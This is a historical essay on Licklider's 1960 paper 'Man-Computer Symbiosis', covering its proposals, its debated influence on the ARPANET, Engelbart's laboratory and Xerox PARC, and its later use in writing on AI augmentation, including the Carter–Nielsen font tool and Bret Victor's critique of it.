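# The reception and influence of J. C. R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

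## What did Licklider propose in 1960?

"Man-Computer Symbiosis" is an eight-page paper that the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published in March 1960. The title is his term for a close working partnership in which people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work between decisions. He hoped to see such partnerships within a few years and expected them to produce the main intellectual advances until machines alone could do most thinking better. Historians of computing have connected the paper with the rise of personal, hands-on computing and of computer networks, and writers on artificial intelligence have used the idea for their own purposes.

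Licklider (1915–1990) first became known for his research on hearing, at Harvard and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1957 he moved to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a small acoustics consulting firm that agreed to buy him a digital computer. In October 1962 he became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the computing branch of the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (Fano, 1998, *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*).

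### Computing around 1960

Most people who used a large computer at the time never touched it. They relied on batch processing. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) describes how this worked at MIT. The user handed in a program on punched cards, and an auxiliary machine copied the cards to magnetic tape. The main computer read one job at a time from the tape, ran it, and wrote the output to a second tape for printing later. Robert Taylor, a later director of IPTO, recalled that users gave their cards to someone and went away "for hours or days". He wrote this in his preface to *In Memoriam* (1990), Digital Equipment Corporation's memorial reprint of Licklider's paper.

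Batch processing made economic sense because it kept expensive computers busy. A top IBM scientific machine of the early 1960s cost about $3.5 million. But programmers had to wait for their turn, and they typically needed several runs to get a program working. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) estimated in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* that each bug usually took several hours to remove, if not a whole day.

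In interactive computing, a person and a computer exchange input and output directly. A few research computers already allowed this. Licklider had used one of them, the TX-2, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defence. The TX-2 had a screen and a light pen for pointing at things on it. But a person at a console spends most of the time reading and thinking, and leaving a computer idle during that time was expensive.

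Time-sharing lets several people use one computer at once. The computer runs each user's program in turn for a short burst. If every program gets a turn within about a fifth of a second, roughly a human reaction time, the computer seems to each user to respond at once. When *n* people request work at the same moment, each gets on average 1/*n* of the computer's speed. Corbató and colleagues thought this slowdown mattered little, since each step in debugging needs little computation. John McCarthy, one of the technique's main advocates, defined time-sharing as letting each user behave as though in sole control of a computer (McCarthy (1983), *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*).

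### The fig tree and the two aims

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and its wasp. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, and the tree depends on the wasp for pollination, so neither can do without the other. This is symbiosis, the "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms".

Symbiosis requires two dissimilar organisms, and in Licklider's view older systems of humans and machines contained only one. The human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machine extended the operator's arm or eye. Licklider called this "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from the engineer J. D. North.

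In some large automated control systems, Licklider wrote, people remained mainly to do the jobs that the designers had failed to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He described such systems in general but had SAGE, the American air defence network, in mind. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, found an oral report to the Air Force from November 1958 among Licklider's papers, in which he complained that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". The report apparently contains his first written use of "man-computer symbiosis".

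"Man-Computer Symbiosis" set out two aims. The first was to bring computers into the formulation of problems. Computers in 1960 solved problems that people had already formulated, and programmers had to foresee every alternative. If an unforeseen one arose, the whole process stopped. Licklider saw no need for symbiosis when a problem could be thought through in advance. But many problems are very hard to think through in advance and could be solved sooner by guided trial and error, with the computer revealing flaws in the reasoning along the way. Other problems could not even be formulated without a computer's help.

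The second aim was help in real time, while a decision is still open. Licklider's example was a general directing a battle by batch processing. The general formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. It produces a sheet of paper 20 feet long, full of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating. By then the battle is over. A faster processor would have made almost no difference, because the calculation takes less than a minute and the delay comes from getting the question to the machine and the answer back.

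### A study with one subject

Licklider's proposal assumed that the things computers do well take up a large part of intellectual work, and he admitted that this assumption might need justifying. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, like those industrial engineers made of manual work, and had found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of how he spent his own working hours.

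Keeping records soon became Licklider's main activity, and he gave up the level of detail he had planned. The result still gave him pause, because about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think", to decide something or to learn something he needed to know. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. After he had spent several hours converting the figures, he needed only a few seconds to see what they meant.

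He told a similar story when Aspray and Norberg asked him where the paper had come from (*J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, 1988). He said it came largely out of "some measurements I made on myself" rather than a particular research project. He also remembered that a former student, Jerry Elkind, had a stack of graphs that nobody could view all at once. They inked heavy blobs over the data points, laid a hundred or so sheets on the floor of an MIT building, and looked down from a mezzanine, which made the pattern obvious.

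Licklider's sample of one shows that at least one productive researcher, by his own reckoning, spent most of his working time on preparation, but it can't show how common that was. Licklider acknowledged this, calling the sampling inadequate and writing that he hoped his own pattern was not typical but feared it was. The figure is also less reliable than it looks. Licklider gave no log, list of categories or total of hours. He did the work, recorded it and decided what counted as thinking himself, and by August 1957 he was also drafting a proposal for a computer system to help people think.

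Later retellings have made Licklider's study sound more rigorous and its result more clear-cut than he did. Fano calls the study "detailed and lengthy" and counts the whole 85 per cent as routine clerical or mechanical work. Licklider described the analysis in its heading as preliminary and informal, and he said only that the activities were "mainly" clerical or mechanical. What he called getting into a position to think included some learning as well as plotting and calculating.

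If we take the figure at face value and assume that a computer did all the preparation instantly, only 15 per cent of the time would remain, so five days' work would take less than a day. This is an upper limit on the time saved, and Licklider did not calculate it himself. He also reported that clerical feasibility, more than intellectual capability, had governed his choice of what to attempt "to an embarrassingly great extent". If that was true of other researchers, the studies they never began were a greater loss than the hours spent on preparation. His diary could not establish this for anyone else. The IEEE Computer Society's biography *Joseph C. R. Licklider* quotes his later remark that "a lot hinged on" the diary study.

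### Who does what

Licklider based the division of labour on a comparison of people and computers. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with a great many channels active in parallel, able to change their plans in response to new information. Computers, in his account, are fast and accurate, but they do only one or a few elementary operations at a time and stick to their programs. He conceded that a rigorous version of the comparison would need many qualifications. He also expected that in many operations the human and computer contributions would blend so thoroughly that they would be hard to separate.

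Where the roles of people and computers did separate, Licklider expected people to set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". They would ask the questions, form the hypotheses, think up the models, set the criteria and judge what the equipment produced. They would also handle very improbable situations, whose combined probability is often too large to neglect, and fill the gaps wherever the computer had no suitable routine.

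The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model and test it against data. It would answer questions, simulate mechanisms, calculate, and plot graphs in whatever way the person asked, or in several ways if the person wasn't sure. It would make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action when there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. Licklider also wanted it to diagnose, match patterns and recognise relevance as much as it profitably could, but with "a clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

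Licklider proposed that the computer would have some share in judgment from the start, and that only humans would set goals, at least in the early years. He did not say what would happen after that.

### What was still missing

The equipment and programs that Licklider's proposal required did not exist in 1960, and much of "Man-Computer Symbiosis" lists what would have to be built.

Time-sharing came first, because a large computer was "too fast and too costly" to think along with one person. McCarthy recalled explaining the idea to Licklider at BBN around 1960, and Licklider thought in 1988 that he had probably first heard of it in a conference talk at about the same time. Better evidence than either man's memory decades later is Licklider's manuscript of August 1957, in which Kita found a description of a computer that a number of people operate "on a time-sharing basis".

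Licklider went on from time-sharing to imagine a "thinking center" 10 or 15 years in the future, which would combine the functions of a library with advanced information retrieval and the symbiotic functions he had described. He thought the idea could easily grow into a network, with high-capacity lines linking the centers and leased lines running to each user. The users would share the cost of the huge memories and elaborate programs. The 1960 paper covers all this in one short paragraph and presents the network as an application of its main idea. The encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* points out that the 1957 manuscript had given such a network far more prominence.

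Memory was the next obstacle. Storing any appreciable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars, so Licklider proposed keeping figures and references in the computer and leaving the rest in books. Users would also need to find things by name or by pattern without searching through everything in order. He described one promising scheme, the "trie" memory of his BBN colleague Edward Fredkin, which stores a word as a path through branching points, one letter at a time, so that "man" and "mantle" share their first three steps.

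Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People are given a goal, he observed, while computers must be given the steps for reaching it. A person traveling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't set out with every turn written down. He saw two ways to narrow this gap. Programs might learn to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, though so far this had been demonstrated only in principle. Or a person might combine existing pieces of program by calling their names, a simpler method that he thought researchers had neglected.

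Licklider thought displays and controls were the least advanced area of computing. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and he knew of none that was as convenient as a pencil and a doodle pad. He wanted a desk surface on which person and computer could both draw and write. The person would sketch a rough curve or print a symbol in block capitals, and the computer would replace it with a precise version. He also wanted a large wall display for teams, supplemented by smaller individual screens.

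The last item Licklider discussed was speech. He doubted that company presidents needed to talk to computers, since business usually moves slowly enough for briefings. A military commander, however, might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision and no time to learn to type. Laboratory systems had already recognised spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy. Real-time partnership would probably require a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and specialists agreed that no one could yet build a system to recognise that many. Licklider reported that several organisations would gladly try to do it in five years, provided that people spoke clearly and without unusual accents.

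### The interim

Near the start of the paper, Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", because machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered their own. He noted that a program by Herbert Gelernter already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and made similar mistakes. Licklider chose to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, among whom he counted himself, by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Later accounts tend to omit this passage, as Fano's summary of the paper does.

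Kita reads the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" as a statement of opposition to automation. But Licklider conceded that thinking machines would eventually take over, and he raised no objection to them in principle. He objected only to planning as if full automation were close. He expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances.

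Licklider based his timeline on the work of a study group on the Air Force's future research, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance" until 1980. Kita traces this estimate to the 1958 Air Force study for which Licklider himself had delivered the report on symbiosis, and there he had put the wait at 10 to 20 years. The 1980 date left 20 years from 1960. Licklider guessed that building the partnership would take about five of them, leaving 15 years to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", but however long the period lasted, he expected it to be intellectually "the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

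## Did the idea shape the ARPANET, Engelbart's work and Xerox PARC?

*The Dream Machine* (Viking, 2001; reissued by Stripe Press, 2018), a biography of Licklider by the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop, makes the best-known case for his influence. The book is also a history of computing from John von Neumann to Steve Jobs. According to Lisa Messeri (2006), in *Review of Waldrop's The Dream Machine*, a paper for an MIT course, its main claim is that Licklider was a catalyst who brought together people, money and ideas. Waldrop also placed the start of the story earlier, writing that windows, icons, mice and word processors "actually come at the end of the story, not at the beginning" (quoted on the website Hacklines).

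Reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews gave the first edition a starred review and introduced Licklider as the man who put "personal" in "personal computers". The blog Marginal Revolution (2018) called the content essential. Messeri placed the book closer to science writing than to the academic study of science. Hacklines recommended it and said Licklider's life made a "convenient backbone" because he met so many notable people. But he could have met them all without influencing their work, so the claim that he did influence it needs checking case by case.

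### Robert Taylor

The best evidence that "Man-Computer Symbiosis" changed anyone's plans comes from Robert Taylor, who became director of IPTO in 1966 and started the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

In the 1950s Taylor was writing a thesis at the University of Texas on how people locate sounds, and he needed a computer for a long statistical calculation. The computer centre offered him only batch processing with punched cards, so he refused and used a desk calculator. About a year later, while working on the Pershing missile in Florida, he read Licklider's paper. "I just lit up," he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008). He saw it as the answer to his "key punch dilemma", and said that reading it "pretty much determined" what he would do with the rest of his life.

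Taylor was speaking almost 50 years later about a man who had become a close friend, but Taylor's own career fits his account. At NASA he funded Engelbart's research because it was close to what Licklider had described, and he then moved to IPTO. He had already called the paper "a guide for decades of computer research to follow" in his preface to the 1990 memorial reprint.

Taylor already disliked punched cards, and the paper gave him something to work on instead. Another computer scientist described a similar effect in the IEEE Computer Society biography, writing that the paper "refined my own realization" that a new age of computing was coming.

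Licklider also helped Taylor personally. Soon after Licklider arrived at ARPA, he invited the other government officials who funded computer research to his office, and when Taylor walked in, Licklider started talking about Taylor's thesis. In 1965 Licklider and his successor at IPTO, Ivan Sutherland, recruited Taylor as Sutherland's deputy. Sutherland didn't know Taylor, who suspected that Licklider had recommended him.

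Taylor thought Licklider's least-known achievement, his support for graduate education in computer science, might also be his most significant. According to the preface in the Digital Equipment Corporation reprint, no American university granted a PhD in the field before Licklider went to ARPA. His programme then paid for the research on which Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford built their graduate programmes. The reprint is a memorial and so likely to praise him, but its account of funding and institutions supports Waldrop's picture of Licklider as someone who brought people and funds together.

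### The ARPANET

Licklider went to Washington to promote interactive computing and set out to create six or eight time-sharing systems at universities and non-profit organisations. In June 1988 he told James Pelkey that the idea of tying them together in a network had been "inescapable" (Computer History Museum's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016)). But his contractors struggled just to make the time-sharing systems work.

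In 1963 Licklider returned to the network idea of his 1960 paper in a memo to the researchers he was funding. He addressed them as "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". He spent three of the memo's eight pages imagining how an experimental psychologist might use a computer network from a console with a screen and a light pen. He suspected that most or all of the computers would operate together "only on rare occasions", but he wanted them to be able to.

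The memo is now famous, but it seems to have had little effect at the time. Taylor said in 2008 that he and Licklider "never talked about the intergalactic network". Taylor had taken the phrase to mean the researchers scattered around the country, though he granted that Licklider might have meant computers as well. The example of the psychologist at the console leaves little doubt that Licklider did mean computers too.

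Licklider made no large claims for the memo either. He told Pelkey that his office had discussed the network in a "semi-humorous way", and that the name was "intentionally grandiloquent" because nobody expected to build it soon. In his account, the idea "ceased to be funny" when Taylor took it up. When Pelkey asked whether earlier work on networks had influenced him, Licklider said he didn't think his own thinking was "all that pertinent".

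Taylor took it up in February 1966, when he told ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, that he wanted a network to "connect these timesharing systems that Lick had set up". Herzfeld gave him a million dollars from another programme. In popular accounts, Taylor asked for the network because each terminal in his office worked with only one distant computer. He agreed that this was silly, but said his main reason was social. Wherever IPTO had paid for a time-sharing system, its users had discovered one another's programs, data and interests, and had become a community. He wanted that to happen across the country.

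There is good evidence that Licklider contributed to the ARPANET by funding the systems it was meant to connect. Taylor also said that Herzfeld understood the proposal at once because he had kept up with Licklider's work. There is much less evidence that Licklider's writings on networks guided the project. Kita concludes that Licklider's time-sharing programme supported the ARPANET, but that neither the 1960 idea of thinking centers nor the 1963 memo directly set IPTO's plans for it.

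Larry Roberts, the engineer who managed the project, described a more direct influence, an informal discussion with Licklider at a conference in Hot Springs, Virginia, in November 1964. When Pelkey read this account aloud, Licklider replied, "I can't totally confirm that". He did remember a train journey to a conference, during which Robert Fano decided to set up Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing project. But IPTO was already funding Project MAC in 1963, so Licklider was probably thinking of an earlier conference.

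Taylor rejected Roberts's story. He pointed out that Roberts had published on graphics, not networks, and had spent most of 1966 refusing to become an "ARPA bureaucrat". Taylor finally asked Herzfeld to telephone the director of Lincoln Laboratory, where Roberts worked. The laboratory got 51 per cent of its money from ARPA, and Herzfeld told the director that it would be in the laboratory's best interest, and Roberts's, for Roberts to take the job. Roberts took it a few weeks later.

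Both accounts could be true, since Roberts could have found networks interesting in 1964 and still not wanted an office job in Washington. The 1964 link is plausible but unconfirmed, because Roberts and Taylor disagreed about who deserved credit for the network, and the only other person in the conversation couldn't remember it.

Packet switching, the ARPANET's central technique, came from people other than Licklider. It cuts a message into small blocks, which can take different routes and share lines with other traffic before the receiving computer reassembles them. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation worked it out in the early 1960s for a network that could survive a nuclear attack, and Donald Davies independently developed similar ideas in England. Roy Rosenzweig (1998), in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, a review of four histories of the internet, quotes Roberts on reading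 Baran's reports in 1967: "suddenly I learned how to route packets".

Licklider already knew about Baran's work. He thought he had come across it in an Air Force study group, and he had read a good part of its eleven volumes. He told Pelkey that he realised only very late that the ARPA network group had never heard of it. Briefing the group was no longer his job, since he had left IPTO in July 1964, but he failed to make the kind of connection that a catalyst ought to make.

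### The computer as a communication device

In April 1968, when the ARPANET had funding but no working connections, Licklider and Taylor published "The Computer as a Communication Device". They predicted that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face.

Their argument depends on their definition of communication as "cooperative modeling". Everyone at a project meeting has a different mental picture of the project's goals and progress. People communicate when they compare these pictures and bring them closer together, which is hard while the pictures stay in their heads. A computer can put a model on a screen where everyone can see it, question it and change it.

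People in different cities would need a network to do this. Telephone companies rented lines for at least a minute at a time, but someone working at a console sends data in short bursts with long gaps between them. Licklider and Taylor therefore proposed an experimental network of time-shared computers that would interleave many users' messages on the same lines.

The 1960 paper was about a person working with a computer, but by 1968 Licklider was writing about partnerships between people connected by computers. The 1968 article can't have inspired the ARPANET, because Taylor had obtained the money two years earlier, but it did anticipate how people would use the network. In the autumn of 1971 the ARPANET carried barely 2 per cent of the traffic it could handle, according to Rosenzweig. The next year Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at BBN, decided on his own initiative to write a program for sending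 mail across the network, and by 1973 e-mail made up three-quarters of the traffic.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. He wanted to build computer systems that extend a person's ability to solve problems, an approach called intelligence augmentation. His group invented the mouse, and in December 1968 it gave a famous public demonstration of its "On-Line System" for writing, editing and organising work on a screen.

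Engelbart had this aim long before he could have read Licklider's paper. In a 1986 talk, he dated his commitment to "early 1951" (Engelbart, in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*). An article on the Computer History Museum website traces his vision to "As We May Think", in which the scientist Vannevar Bush imagined a desk-sized machine for storing and linking documents. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, add cybernetics, artificial intelligence and the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf as influences. Whorf's work convinced Engelbart that tools shape how people think, so working methods and machines had to develop together.

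Engelbart's 1962 report, "Augmenting Human Intellect", cites Licklider's 1960 paper in a short survey of related work. Engelbart wrote that Licklider had provided "the most general clear case for the modern computer" and had coined the term "man-computer symbiosis". He discussed Bush's article at much greater length, calling it the earliest of these works and "one of the most directly stimulating". He also warned that he had put his framework together from "smatterings picked up in many places" and couldn't credit them all, so his citations are an imperfect guide to what influenced him. Still, they suggest that he saw Licklider as an ally who had arrived at a similar idea.

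Engelbart's early funding also came from outside ARPA. By 1959 he had permission from SRI to pursue his own research, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. His laboratory's 1967 report, *Study For The Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, records that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported the basic conceptual work. Licklider told Pelkey that the project was "a going concern before ARPA got its hand on it". NASA contributed too, through Taylor, who said that its money had paid for the mouse. But Licklider started ARPA's support in 1963, and it lasted twelve years.

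Licklider's support came with a condition that slowed Engelbart down. Engelbart had proposed an interactive workstation with its own local computer, but Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to the Q-32, a large computer hundreds of miles away in Santa Monica whose time-sharing system was unfinished. Engelbart later called the first year "very unproductive relative to the purposes and plan of our project", in a passage that Kita quotes.

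Engelbart influenced Licklider as well. The main example in the 1968 article is a project meeting that Engelbart organised at SRI. The participants sat around a square of tables with six television monitors in the middle. The monitors showed each speaker's outline, the speaker could call up the files behind it, and anyone could point at something with a mouse. Licklider and Taylor thought the group had done in two days what might normally have taken a week, though they had no comparison to support this.

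The Doug Engelbart Institute also says Engelbart was "absolutely thrilled" when Taylor announced the ARPANET in 1967. Bardini and Friedewald found that when Taylor raised the idea in 1966, Engelbart's first reaction was "Why would anyone want to do that?" He changed his mind, and in April 1967 he volunteered his laboratory as the network's information centre, which displeased his staff. SRI had been on the distribution list for Licklider's 1963 memo. If Engelbart still needed persuading three years later, the memo hadn't done much to spread the idea of a network.

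### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Researchers there built the Alto, a personal computer with a screen and a mouse, and linked Altos in a local network.

Licklider's clearest connection to PARC is Taylor, who went to work there after leaving IPTO. Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, who had been instrumental in creating Engelbart's On-Line System, also left SRI for PARC with several colleagues in 1970 and 1971. Licklider recalled giving Xerox a small contract, worth about $25,000 a year at most, to bring the company into "the ARPA circle", but he didn't say when, so the contract may be older than PARC.

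Licklider's ideas could have reached PARC through these moves, but the moves don't show how much of the Alto's design came from him. PARC also abandoned part of his approach. He had funded large computers that many people shared, while the Alto gave each user a whole machine.

Wesley Clark, who designed the TX-2, had long wanted something closer to the Alto, a computer that a person could use directly, with a good display. According to Taylor, Clark passed Licklider's office at Lincoln Laboratory, found him poring over figures, and took him down the hall to see the TX-2. In 1960 Clark argued against time-sharing in an MIT study group, and he later consulted for Taylor's group at Xerox. Licklider had made interactive computing a goal for Taylor and many others, but at PARC they pursued it with the kind of machine that Clark had favoured.

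### Visionary or military planner?

Kita thinks Licklider's reputation as the father of graphical, interactive computing doesn't fit the early 1960s. Eight of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963 were working on time-sharing, and early time-sharing systems couldn't support much graphics. One of Kita's examples is the year Engelbart lost with the Q-32.

This is a fair criticism of how Licklider spent his budget, but it doesn't show that he undervalued graphics. He greatly admired Sketchpad, a program that let people draw on the TX-2's screen with a light pen, and he asked its creator, Sutherland, to succeed him. Sutherland then made graphics a priority but was less committed to symbiosis. He predicted that in the distant future people would lose interest in working with computers this way, because computers would deal with the world directly.

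Kita attributes the preference for time-sharing to Licklider's hopes for a network, because time-sharing would let many people use the same store of knowledge, as his thinking centers required. Kita traces the centers to SAGE, the air defence system that Licklider had complained about in 1958. SAGE had digital computers at separate sites, which collected radar data over telephone lines and showed it to officers on screens. Licklider had worked on air defence research since 1951, when he joined an MIT study as what he called "a token psychologist". He titled his 1957 manuscript "The Truly SAGE System", and wrote in 1978 that "both interactive computing and networking had their origins in the SAGE system".

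Historians disagree about how much this military background matters. Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon, in a popular history of the ARPANET, present its builders as peaceful engineers who wanted to share computers. Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, in their history of IPTO, tie the office's work to the Pentagon's need for better command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. They quote Licklider telling another official that ARPA should fund only research with "a good prospect" of solving the Defense Department's problems. Paul Edwards goes further, tracing Licklider's interest in people and machines to wartime research at Harvard on noise in battlefield communications. He describes Licklider as deeply wanting to contribute to new military technology.

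Rosenzweig, who compared these books, distrusted histories built around great men and thought that bureaucratic teams had done more to create the internet than inspired individuals had. He also noted that BBN, which built the ARPANET, had helped to fund Hafner and Lyon's book, and that Norberg and O'Neill's began as a Defense Department contract. He was writing three years before *The Dream Machine* came out, but his objection applies to any account that puts one person at the centre.

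The military background explains why IPTO existed and had so much money, but not what Licklider spent it on. The 1961 study that led to the office's creation was about computers in command and control and did not mention time-sharing, which Licklider added to the agenda himself.

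## How have writers on AI used the idea?

Carter and Nielsen (2017) published *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* in the online journal *Distill* in December of that year. The essay describes how AI could give people new ways to think. It traces this aim to Engelbart's 1962 report, and from there to Alan Kay at PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple, but doesn't mention Licklider. Engelbart had cited Licklider's 1960 paper, so any influence Licklider had on the essay came indirectly, through Engelbart. A resemblance between the paper and the essay doesn't show that Carter and Nielsen drew on Licklider.

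Carter and Nielsen write that AI and intelligence augmentation have often competed for funding and talented researchers. In their account, AI research has tried to hand whole intellectual tasks to machines, while augmentation research has had people and machines work together. Licklider shared aims with both fields, since he was enthusiastic about AI but wanted partnership first. Carter and Nielsen propose combining the two fields by using AI to build new tools for augmentation.

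### The font tool

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter contains 4,096 values, one per pixel. James Wexler trained a neural network on more than 50,000 fonts from the web until it could draw a close approximation of a letter from only 40 numbers. Different sets of 40 numbers give different fonts, including some not in the training data.

To make a font bolder, the tool averages each of the 40 numbers across a group of bold fonts, then subtracts the averages for a group of non-bold fonts. Carter and Nielsen call the result the "bolding vector". The tool adds some of this vector to the numbers for any font, and the network draws the new font. The more it adds, the bolder the font becomes.

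Here is the arithmetic with invented figures, for an imaginary network that needs only two numbers per font.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the bold fonts | 7 | 4 |
| Average of the non-bold fonts | 3 | 3 |
| Difference (the bolding vector) | 4 | 1 |
| A font to make bolder | 1 | 5 |
| The same font plus half the difference | 3 | 5.5 |

The real tool adds in a slightly more complicated way, because its network requires every set of 40 numbers, treated as an arrow in space, to have the same length.

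Making an "A" bold by adding pixels around its edges soon fills in the hole at the top. The font tool avoids this by moving the bar of the "A" down and thickening the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside. Professional designers often preserve the hole too, because it keeps the letter legible. The network learned this rule from examples, without anyone programming it in. Users can also make their own controls. If they put 5 to 10 sans-serif fonts in one box and 5 to 10 serif fonts in another, the tool works out how to make any font more like either group.

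Carter and Nielsen admitted that the results were crude. Many of the generated fonts had no tail on the capital "Q", and heavy bolding roughened the edges and wore away the serifs. They also doubted that a single vector could suit every font, since designers bold serif and sans-serif fonts quite differently. A vector found by subtracting averages can also pick up unwanted patterns. In some models of human faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures.

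### Outsourcing thought and changing it

People often think of a computer as something that answers questions, such as which move to play in a game of Go. Carter and Nielsen call this "cognitive outsourcing". They contrast it with "cognitive transformation", in which a tool changes the operations and representations that people think with. Descartes made such a change in 1637 by showing how to express geometry in algebra. On a humbler scale, practised Photoshop users can think of applying the clone stamp to a particular layer, which nobody could have thought of before such programs existed. Someone who used the font tool for long enough might likewise come to think of a font as something they can move by degrees towards bold or serif.

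Licklider's division of labour is mostly outsourcing, though the person hands over only the preparation. The computer would plot the graph, and the person would read it much as before. Licklider also hoped for something more, a partnership that would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He gave the computer one job that comes close to cognitive transformation, which was to turn "static equations or logical statements into dynamic models" so that a person could examine how they behaved.

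Licklider expected new thinking to come from the person and the computer while they worked together. But Carter and Nielsen want users to absorb the tool's operations into their own thinking, as people absorb algebra, and they could keep some of what they absorb when the computer is off.

### Does the tool teach its user?

Carter and Nielsen sent a draft to Bret Victor, an interface designer who had worked at Apple. He answered on 18 November 2017 that his notes might seem oppositional "because, well, I'm opposed". His reply, *Is this the civilization we really want?*, is online.

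Victor's main objection concerned the draft's claim that the network had inferred the rule about preserving the hole in the "A" and that the interface made this available to the user. He asked whether the user gained the bolded font or knowledge of the principle. He argued that a tool augments people's intelligence only if they come away with a better understanding of their field, so it isn't enough for the tool to have that understanding. He thought a good book or class on type design would pass this test, but a program that blends other people's fonts would not.

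Victor also feared that such tools would make people weaker. He quoted Kay's comparison of a car, in which muscles wither, with a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's effort. As evidence, he cited Sherry Turkle's book *Simulation and Its Discontents*, which he summarized as describing students and professionals who worked faster with computational tools but understood less. That evidence concerns other software, and he offered none about people using the font tool.

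This fear applies to Licklider's proposal too. His fig tree and wasp depend on each other completely, and he presented that dependence as productive. Some of the preparatory work he wanted to give to computers may also have taught him something. Converting six sets of figures by hand is tedious, but it forces a researcher to notice how each experimenter defined the measurements.

Carter and Nielsen published the essay 16 days after Victor's email and thanked him in it. Most of the passages he had quoted stayed almost unchanged, including the one about the "A". But in the essay they conceded much of his main point. They described the principle as "merely implicit in the model" and added that a better system would find ways to bring such principles to the user's attention, though they thought they were "a long way from that point". They claimed that the font tool could change how people think,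 but they reported no test of whether its users learned anything about type design.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose "white box agents", which are closer to what Victor wanted. These agents would show users the sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties behind a result. A white-box font tool, for example, would show the user why it had moved the bar of the "A". Unger and Narayanan think coding agents that produced only machine code, which people can't readily read or revise, would replace software engineers, whereas agents that write source code can amplify engineers' abilities.

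Jarrahi (2026), in *What Is Being Augmented by AI*, separates improving a process from developing the person who takes part in it. If an AI proofreader improves an email, that doesn't show that the writer has learned to write better. Jarrahi reserves "human augmentation" for lasting growth in a person's knowledge, judgment and ability to act, which is close to Victor's standard.

### Creativity and the value of growth

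Victor also objected that choosing among generated designs is selection, not creation. He argued that a font gets much of its meaning from its history, which a network that processes only pixels does not capture. When he used the typeface Optima in a design at Apple, his boss told him that the company was not "an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics". He added that invention means leaving behind what people believe to be natural, while these tools keep their users within it. He acknowledged that the draft discussed this last point in a later section.

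In the published essay, Carter and Nielsen distinguish two kinds of creativity. They wrote that much everyday craft consists of "competent recombination of the best existing practices", and they thought generative tools were promising for that. Victor replied that the phrase did not at all describe what he felt when making music or writing an essay.

The other kind of creativity produces new principles, as Picasso's painting did. Carter and Nielsen accepted that some models can't do this directly, because a perfectly trained one only reproduces the range of its training data. They suggested several ways around this. Artists were already getting interesting results from imperfect models, and an interface could deliberately lead users towards improbable images. A person can also give a system an input unlike anything in its training. For example, the program pix2pix had learned to turn outlines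 of cats into pictures of cats, and it produced strange cats when people gave it strange outlines, such as a spiral.

Carter and Nielsen also imagined training a more powerful model on paintings made before cubism, then discovering cubism by exploring the model. Victor asked why that would be good, since for him the beauty of cubism lies in what an artist tells a viewer about being human. Carter and Nielsen were asking whether a tool could lead people to new forms. Better software might do that, but it couldn't settle Victor's question of whether a form is worth having if nobody meant anything by it.

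They largely agree, though, on the value of personal growth. Carter and Nielsen allow that machines may eventually exceed people at all or most cognitive tasks. They argue that changing how people think would still be worthwhile, as there is pleasure and value in learning to play chess well even though machines play it better. Licklider gave no such reason for continuing the partnership. He valued it for the intellectual advances it would bring, so his case for it weakens once machines can make those advances alone. The case for personal growth would still apply then, but only if the tools help people to grow, which Victor doubted.

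### Was it a "co-equal partnership"?

Papers published in 2026 often cite Licklider, usually as the founder of human-AI collaboration. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on the subject, Tong (2026) describes Licklider's vision as one of "deep, co-equal partnership". Tong bases this on Licklider's wish to think with a computer as one thinks "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

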